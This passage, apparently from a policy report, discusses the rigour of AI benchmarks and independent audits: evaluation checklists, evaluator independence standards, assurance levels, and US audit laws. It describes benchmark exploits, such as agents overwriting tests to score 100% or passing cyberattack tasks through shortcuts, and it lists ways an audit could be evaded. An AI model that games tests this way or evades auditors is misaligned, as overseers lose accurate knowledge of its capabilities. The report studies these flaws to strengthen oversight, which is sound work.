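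Better evidence comes from researchers who used a checklist and measured how the scores changed. The network refers evaluators who test agents to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Zhu, Jin and colleagues based its checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience.

The checklist has three parts. The first covers whether a model can succeed at a task only if it has the ability being tested. For example, agents should have no access to the correct answers, and each task should start from a clean environment. The second covers whether the marking is correct, and its items depend on the marking method. Evaluators who use another language model as the marker need evidence that it is accurate, and those who use software tests need to check that the tests cover unusual cases. The third covers reporting, such as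 whether the benchmark's makers disclose known faults and estimate their effect.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the marking, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure how much particular faults changed the scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An agent that returns nothing scores 38% |
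| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests miss errors that appear with other data layouts | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The marking accepts padded or empty answers | Performance 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Real websites changed after release | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

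On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, which scored 35 percent. Some of the airline tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the customer can't change. The right response is to leave the booking alone, so an agent that does nothing passes. Evaluators can look for this fault by running an agent that returns nothing and investigating every task it passes. The check takes very little work and no knowledge of airlines.

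Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks broke because the websites they relied on had changed, so checking the benchmark once before release was not enough. Anyone who reuses it needs to confirm that the tasks still work.

Even small faults in a benchmark can matter when models have similar scores. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair. Correcting for weak tests changed 24 percent of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard.

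The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, an intruder sends a website's database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then times the reply. CVE-Bench counted the attack as a success if the command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in their request, which inflated performance by 32.5 percent.

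In another kind of attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. In trial runs, agents passed this task suspiciously often. They could contact the server themselves without going through the website, and blocking this direct access lowered their success rate by 10 percent. Overall, the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

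This is the best direct evidence so far that a procedural checklist can reduce errors in AI evaluation. For CVE-Bench, the evidence comes from comparing scores before and after specific repairs, so the cause of the change is clear. The trial runs also show the advantage of a checklist item that requires an action rather than just ticking a box.

It is much less clear how well the checklist would work for anyone else. Its creators, who know benchmarks unusually well, applied it themselves. They had also based some of its items on faults that other researchers had already found in the same benchmarks, including KernelBench and SWE-bench, so the checklist was bound to detect those. CVE-Bench is a single case, and the researchers did not compare the checklist with an equally careful review without one. A fairer test would give twenty reviewers the same benchmarks with known faults and the same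 number of hours, give ten randomly chosen reviewers the checklist, and count how many faults each group found.

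## Rules on independence, access and disclosure for outside evaluators

A checklist can help evaluators find faults in a test, but outside evaluators also need enough access to the model and the right to publish what they find. Developers usually control both, so evaluators have begun to write rules about the terms they work under.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release a standard at its public launch, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard, AEF-1, as the first for evaluating the most capable AI models. The paper cites AEF-1 for its rules that payment must not depend on results, that evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and that evaluators should choose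 their own methods. AEF-1 also covers disclosure of who did the work, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication.

SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has adopted it. SecureBio describes how it applies the standard under five headings:

| Topic | SecureBio's practice | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and asks for one without safety filters or safety training. Says in its report if access was inadequate | The developer, which knows what it provided |
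| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on results. Discloses whether it received funding | Anyone who can read the contract and SecureBio's accounts |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its own reports. Developers see them early so they can identify confidential information | Anyone who can compare the drafts with the published report |
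| Methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings, results and period of access | Any reader can see whether the details are there, but needs the logs to check them |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers can't redact results to hide unfavourable findings. Says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions | Anyone with the unredacted report |

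The request for a version without safety filters matters because filters can hide what a model can do. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. It may be able to answer all 95, and a criminal who bypassed the filter would get those answers. An evaluator who can test only the filtered version can report how often the model refuses, but not how much harm it could do if the filter failed.

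SecureBio followed the rule on inadequate access when it disclosed that it had only four days with OpenAI's Astra.

### Who can check compliance

Outsiders can't easily check most of the promises in the table. A reader can see that SecureBio listed its settings, but not whether a developer pressured SecureBio to soften a sentence. The developer may know, but has little reason to complain about an evaluator that gave in. SecureBio keeps a dated log of changes to its practices and publishes corrections to its reports, which makes it harder for it to abandon a promise unnoticed.

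An inspector with the contract, the drafts and the unredacted report could check most of the rules, probably in a few days. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that would assess whether published evaluations meet AEF-1. The European Commission planned a workshop for July 2026 on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be under the EU's code of practice.

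AEF-1 probably does more to make evaluations reviewable (Claim A) than to reduce errors (Claim B). Rules against contingent fees and developer control should remove some reasons to slant a result, but North could follow every rule in the table and still publish its wrong conclusion.

### What an auditor can conclude with different levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits of whole companies, in which outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information. The auditors agree on the scope and access, gather and analyse evidence, verify it, monitor later changes and report. They can widen the scope if they find something unexpected. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditors keep a record of its objections. Disputes that the two sides can't settle go to arbitration.

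Brundage and colleagues want to audit whole companies because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still miss risks elsewhere in the company. The public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. A safe configuration can also become unsafe when someone adds a new tool or relaxes a filter. If thieves can copy the model's weights, they can run it without the company's filters.

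The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Typical length and rough cost | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
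| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of the system, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine any decision | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |
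| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

Suppose a developer called Corran says that none of its models can help attack a power station, and that it tests every model before staff use it. After three weeks, an AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence that Corran's public model can help with such an attack, but this finding would not cover any model Corran did not mention.

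An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of Corran's own tests, read the records of its release decisions and check that the public is using the model the auditors tested. This could reveal that Corran had published only its best results or skipped a required test. But the auditor would still have to assume Corran was not hiding a model. At AAL-3, the auditor would track how Corran used its computing power and would probably notice a large secret training run. At AAL-4, several teams would also check whether someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

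Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January, they doubted that AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet. SecureBio had four days with Astra, well short of the few weeks that even an AAL-1 audit typically takes.

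These levels make it easier to see when a company is claiming too much. If Corran cites an AAL-1 audit as proof that all its models are safe, a journalist can point out that the auditors examined only one. It is less clear how much the extra access at each level reduces errors. Anka Reuel, who contributed to the paper, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as their scope widens from one model to a system and then to several interacting agents. An AAL-3 audit could therefore address a more important question but answer it less accurately.

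Researchers could test this by planting the same flaws at a cooperating developer and giving some teams AAL-1 access and others AAL-2 access. The paper suggests a weaker check: having a second auditor repeat the work with equivalent access. This would measure whether the auditors agree, but both could miss the same flaw.

The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get some of the resulting work. They know the practical problems well but have an interest in concluding that developers need more outside scrutiny.

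### Three reporting tools and the information they look for

Public reports often leave out information that readers need to judge an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found that the documents developers publish with new models often omit details of the method, and sometimes don't name the outside evaluators. Researchers have designed several tools to expose these gaps.

Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper proposed Audit Cards in 2025. An Audit Card records who did the evaluation, its scope and methods, what access the evaluators had, how they protected the process from interference and who reviewed it. The researchers compared existing evaluation reports with this list and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. SecureBio's practices cover conflicts of interest and access.

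STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the same year, is more specialised, covering chemical and biological tests in developers' reports on their models. Under STREAM, developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to elicit the model's best performance, how people did on the same test and how the results affected their decisions.

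Evaluation Cards work on a much larger scale, covering 101,843 results for 5,816 models. They flag missing prompts and settings, show how much of the expected information is present, separate developers' own results from those of outsiders, and point out differences in how people ran the tests. They also trace each score to its source. For example, a score of 99.4 percent for GPT-5 on "MATH" comes from a subset called MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. Comparing it with another model's score on the full set would be the same mistake as comparing developers' scores on different subsets of SWE-bench Verified.

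Audit Cards are most useful for deciding whether to trust an evaluator, STREAM for judging whether a biological test supports a safety decision, and Evaluation Cards for comparing scores. All three make an evaluator's work easier to review, but none can establish that the reported information is true.

### What evaluators should withhold

The strongest reason for full disclosure is that evaluators choose what to leave out, and readers can't judge details they never see. In its proposal, ISED recommends as much transparency as possible by default. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to disclose:

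- what they intended to measure and the uses to which the result applies
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
- possible conflicts of interest

None of these rules normally requires evaluators to publish their test questions. Publishing the questions and answers of a biological test could help someone make a weapon, and it also lets models memorize them, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. ISED therefore wants disclosure to be proportionate.

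SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. Suppose it splits 200 equally difficult tasks at random into two groups of 100. A model gets 80 right in the shared group and 60 in the private one. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 6.3 percentage points

The 20-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the shared tasks may have leaked. With only 20 tasks in each group, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a leak. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests. If a model can reproduce one of these strings, it has probably trained on a document that contains the test.

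These measures let evaluators keep a test useful without asking the public to trust them completely. A small group of relevant experts could read the private tasks and say publicly whether those tasks support the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits, in which the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor certifies as fair.

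Trade secrets are harder to handle because the developer benefits from a broad definition. How a company trained its model may be valuable to competitors and also essential for judging whether the training rewarded deception. SecureBio's rule that evaluators should say whether redactions affect their conclusions helps because it lets them warn readers without revealing the secret.

### Payment by the developer under test

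An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result still has a reason to please the client, who decides whether to hire it again. Depending on developers for access creates the same problem, even for METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments.

Auditors in other fields often limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent, as Brundage and colleagues note. This would be difficult in AI because there are so few leading developers. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026 and promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal fees from those six would get 16.7 percent from each, which is above both limits. It would need other clients or funding that no single developer controls.

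Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund, initially financed by founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Based on the rough costs in *Frontier AI Auditing*, one AAL-2 audit and four AAL-1 audits a year for each of five developers would cost about $14 million. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so finding qualified people and getting access may be bigger obstacles than money, at least for audits at these levels.

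A common fund would make an evaluator's income depend less on its findings, but only if developers could not choose who receives the money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore treats collecting funds and distributing them as separate problems. Even with such a fund, a developer could refuse access to an evaluator whose last report it disliked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors can. This would discourage developers from refusing access, provided investors or regulators paid attention to the auditor's conclusion.

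### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

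Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it asked only for confidential information to be redacted, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

Anthropic's separate treatment of new evaluators is a serious weakness, because they have the least reputation to protect them from pressure. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a part of Accenture, and Anthropic pays Faculty directly. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, it will both pay for Faculty's reports and approve them.

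The companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Observers could discourage employees from speaking openly. The ban on working at two labs at once protects secrets but would reduce the supply of evaluators in a field with only a few dozen organisations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests measures such as company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on copying, but warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records can undermine their independence. Logs examined only after a suspected leak would interfere less than an observer in the room.

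Concern about future access can influence a report even when evaluators have the final word. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Keeping the draft that OpenAI first saw would at least let an inspector see what changed.

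The open letter on embedded evaluators calls for evaluators to control their own findings. It has more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The White House accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should do it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

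The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something relevant to safety. The effect on other employees may be similar either way, because those who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably say less. A written list of permitted topics would help, as would a protected way to report concerns outside it.

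### What OpenAI and its assessors agreed in November

Developers tend to see outside evaluators as support for their own safety teams. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a process in which internal teams first assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them. Outsiders can confirm the results, add an independent method or supply missing expertise "in appropriate contexts". This makes sense when the developer lacks the specialists to run a biological test. It is less suitable for finding out whether the internal team overlooked something, because the developer would decide which of its own claims to have checked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only validating the company's.

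OpenAI's agreements of 16 November fall between these two views. Depending on the assessment, the company will provide unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. This is unusually deep access for an ordinary outside evaluation. Apollo's four months would also fit the length of an AAL-2 audit.

The terms still give evaluators less access than an employee has. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and it selects which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

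Apollo's terms on publication are more detailed than the September pledges. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under the terms that thezvi reprints, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

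Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the gap appears in the logs, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to attest to the gap, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers wouldn't learn what happened, but they would know that Apollo couldn't publish something relevant. Each of Apollo's two planned reports should list how many attestations Apollo requested and how many OpenAI refused.

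## Laws that require AI audits or register AI auditors

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are set by contract, and OpenAI could have offered worse terms or none. Some legislatures have therefore begun to require audits or regulate auditors. New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, so it offers the most evidence about how such laws work. California and Illinois passed broader laws in 2026, but their main requirements don't apply until 2028 or 2029.

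### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Every year, an independent auditor must check each tool for bias, and the employer must post the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

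The audit centres on one calculation. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects, and the impact ratio compares it with the rate for the most successful group:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a chain of shops called Linden uses a tool to choose which applicants to interview:

| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
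|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 120 of 300 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| July to December | 120 of 300 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Whole year | 240 of 600 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.75 |

Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city's guidance says employers don't have to act on the outcome, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. So Linden could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

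Linden's auditor could also report a better ratio without breaking the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice. An audit of only July to December would give a ratio of 1.00. That might be the right choice if the tool's maker had fixed the tool in July, but readers who learn only that the audit excluded earlier data can't tell whether that happened.

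Missing data can have the same effect by accident. Many employers don't record applicants' race or sex, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Suppose only half of Linden's applicants state their sex, and the records include 80 of the 120 women the tool selected but only 120 of the 280 it rejected. The selection rate for women then appears to be 40 percent. If the men's records are representative, the ratio for the whole year rises from 0.75 to 1.00.

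The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still get a perfect ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, and a lottery with enough applicants would produce a ratio close to 1.00. With few applicants, even a fair tool can look biased. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and gives each of ten women a 40 percent chance, the women's ratio will fall below 0.8 about 38 percent of the time.

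People who do the audits are familiar with these limits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identified problems with the data requirements, the groups covered and the reliability of the data. They drew on their work at Eticas, an auditing firm that built software for these audits. Under the law's procedure, anyone who has the counts can easily recompute one number, but auditors must decide how to get access to the tool, what other evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

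### Employers that posted nothing

Most employers in the available studies had not published an audit. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check what a job applicant could find out about 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers and the required notices for 13.

That is less than 5 percent in each case, but it is not a compliance rate. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The public can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

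Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten.

The city was not much better at finding violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

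The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement relies on complaints, which makes the employers that ignore the law most completely the hardest to catch, since applicants who don't know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain.

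The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* indicates that the city promised improvements. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how these tools affect employees. A state law signed in December 2025 may matter more, because it expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. That law would give Linden more reason to worry about its 0.75, which a rejected applicant might use in court. It also gives employers more reason to prefer an auditor who will leave out the half of the year with bad results.

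The New York evidence is mostly about whether audits happened, not how well auditors did them. The Comptroller reviewed how the city enforced its law against employers, so the findings can't show how often auditors calculated a ratio from bad data. California's two laws focus on the auditors themselves.

### SB 813 and California's designated verifiers

SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate some AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria and application requirements. Individuals, universities, nonprofits and companies can qualify. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use.

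The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate, but its fee can't depend on the result, which is also a rule in AEF-1. To identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

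Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The law doesn't require the IVO to submit its audits, or the agency to inspect them, so an IVO could apply its reported methods badly without the agency noticing.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that take account of poor documentation, conflicts of interest, false statements, weak cybersecurity and conduct that raises doubts about an IVO's competence. South deleted its transcripts, so it would clearly risk suspension or removal for poor documentation. North kept everything but drew the wrong conclusion, so whether it kept its designation would depend on how the agency judges competence and whether anyone read its work closely enough to find the error.

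Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a voluntary, flexible framework. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission on AI standards and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final version creates no commission and defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

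### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It defines a covered audit the same way as SB 813. A team that checks whether a developer followed the safety framework it must publish under California law would probably need to register, but a team that only measures whether a model can break into websites probably would not.

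Registration requires disclosure more than it tests competence. An auditor must list its certifications, name the standards it applies, submit a standard operating procedure and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. These explanations could be useful if clients read them. An auditor that had found 15 of 20 planted flaws could report that result, while one with no evidence would have to omit the claim or admit that it had little support.

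The law is stricter about what happens during an audit. Auditors must have the necessary expertise between them and follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Their report has to include:

- the scope, objectives and results, with the documents needed to support the results
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company has followed its own safety standards, as far as the audit covers them
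- anything in scope that the auditors didn't assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access

Auditors must keep this information, and the documents that support their results, for at least ten years, which is three years longer than financial auditors must keep theirs.

The conflict rules prevent auditors from assessing their own work or taking on a client in which they have an interest that would be expected to impair their judgement. Someone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months can't work on its audit. Auditors also can't seek or accept a job with the company while they take part in the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have extended that ban for 12 months afterwards, but under the final text auditors can apply for a job with the company as soon as their work on the audit ends.

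The agency may investigate an auditor when it receives a complaint. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the violation. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of the law's rules on independence and reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

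It isn't obvious who would complain about a lenient audit. The report goes to the company, which may be happy with it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The most likely complainant is someone who worked on the audit, so the law's ban on retaliating against an auditor's employees who report violations may be among its most important provisions. New York's experience suggests that relying on complaints alone would miss many problems. Financial regulators inspect files whether or not anyone has complained, and California could do the same for a small random sample of audits.

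A duty to follow standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available" is weak when few standards exist, so California also has to decide what a good audit is. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise, by November 2026, on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit and whether to require developers of the most powerful systems to host embedded evaluators.

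### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of the most capable AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state House passed the law, SB 315, by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. From 2028, each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Business groups have often objected to the cost of compulsory audits. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) quotes comments in which the US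 Chamber of Commerce estimated that cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even $600,000 would be only about 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor doesn't need a licence. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

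The auditor's report states whether the developer substantially complied and describes any important departures, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Outsiders will therefore see more of an Illinois audit than of one under AB 1405.

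However, the law could make the auditor's work hard to review. The developer must let the auditor see all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But to protect secrets, it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict taking notes and making or keeping copies. Under those restrictions, a second expert would have no file from which to test the auditor's conclusions. An auditor who wanted to use the same work for a covered audit in California would also struggle to meet that state's ten-year rule.

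An AI auditor could reduce this problem by keeping a list of the document numbers and versions it checked, while the developer stores sealed copies for an inspector. Financial auditors similarly don't have to copy every invoice they check if they record enough for someone else to find it. The Illinois law already makes the developer keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but doesn't require it to keep sealed copies of the evidence.

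The audit also checks a developer against a framework the developer wrote. Suppose Corran, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, promises to test every model's hacking ability before release and uses North's protocol of one attempt per website. The auditor can correctly report that Corran ran the test as promised, although an attacker who kept trying would succeed far more often than the test suggests. A good auditor might object to the protocol, but the law doesn't clearly require that.

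The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to get an audit. The law sets no penalty for an auditor that does the work badly.

| Law | Who may do the work | Who sees the result | Routine review of the auditor's work | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | The public | None specified | Civil penalties for the employer |
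| California, SB 813 | An auditor that the state designates | Depends on the agreement | Yearly report on methods | Loss of designation |
| California, AB 1405 | Any registered auditor that meets the conflict rules | The company | None; the agency investigates complaints | Removal from the register |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A competent outsider with no financial interest | The public and the state, with redactions | None specified | Penalties for the developer |

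A federal law could replace part of this system. Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would require testing under federal law.

### What the EU code asks of an evaluation

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the quality of evaluations more directly than the American laws do. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires their model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

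An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true of the test itself and not caused by a flaw in the method. METR's unwanted penalty term was a failure of internal validity. North's test lacked external validity, because a real attacker wouldn't stop after one attempt. A result is reproducible if other people can get consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. Nobody could try to reproduce South's result, because South had deleted its prompts.

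A developer could satisfy most of the American rules on conflicts of interest and record-keeping and still fail at least one of these requirements. But the appendix describes the qualities of a good evaluation more than the procedure for producing one, so a regulator needs experts to judge whether a developer has complied. External validity is particularly hard to check before release because the best evidence comes from how people later use the model.

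The two approaches could support each other. The Illinois law requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate international standards. If Corran's framework adopted the three European requirements, its Illinois auditor would have a reason to question the one-attempt protocol, in addition to confirming that Corran had used it.

### The case for licensed verifiers

SB 813 is a weaker version of a proposal associated with Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification. Under the full proposal, a government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier that failed to ensure those outcomes could lose its licence.

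Supporters want to combine public goals with private expertise. Governments have few people who can test advanced models, and a detailed testing law could be out of date within months. Competing verifiers would have a reason to invent better tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has also argued that separate verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them.

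Practitioners quoted in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describe problems in the evaluation market that official standards or accreditation could help fix. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, would start with accreditation because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds evaluation infrastructure, says she always has to help clients define a good result because there are no clear standards. This lets her fit a test to its purpose, but it also means that the client helps write the criteria for judging its own system and that two firms' results may not be comparable. Fathom therefore wants codes of conduct, shared standards of practice, accreditation and clearer liability rules.

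### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks licensed verifiers would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the safety of packaged loans, and could switch to a more compliant competitor if an agency refused to give the top rating. The government recognized the agencies, as it would licensed verifiers, but they still gave top ratings to risky packages.

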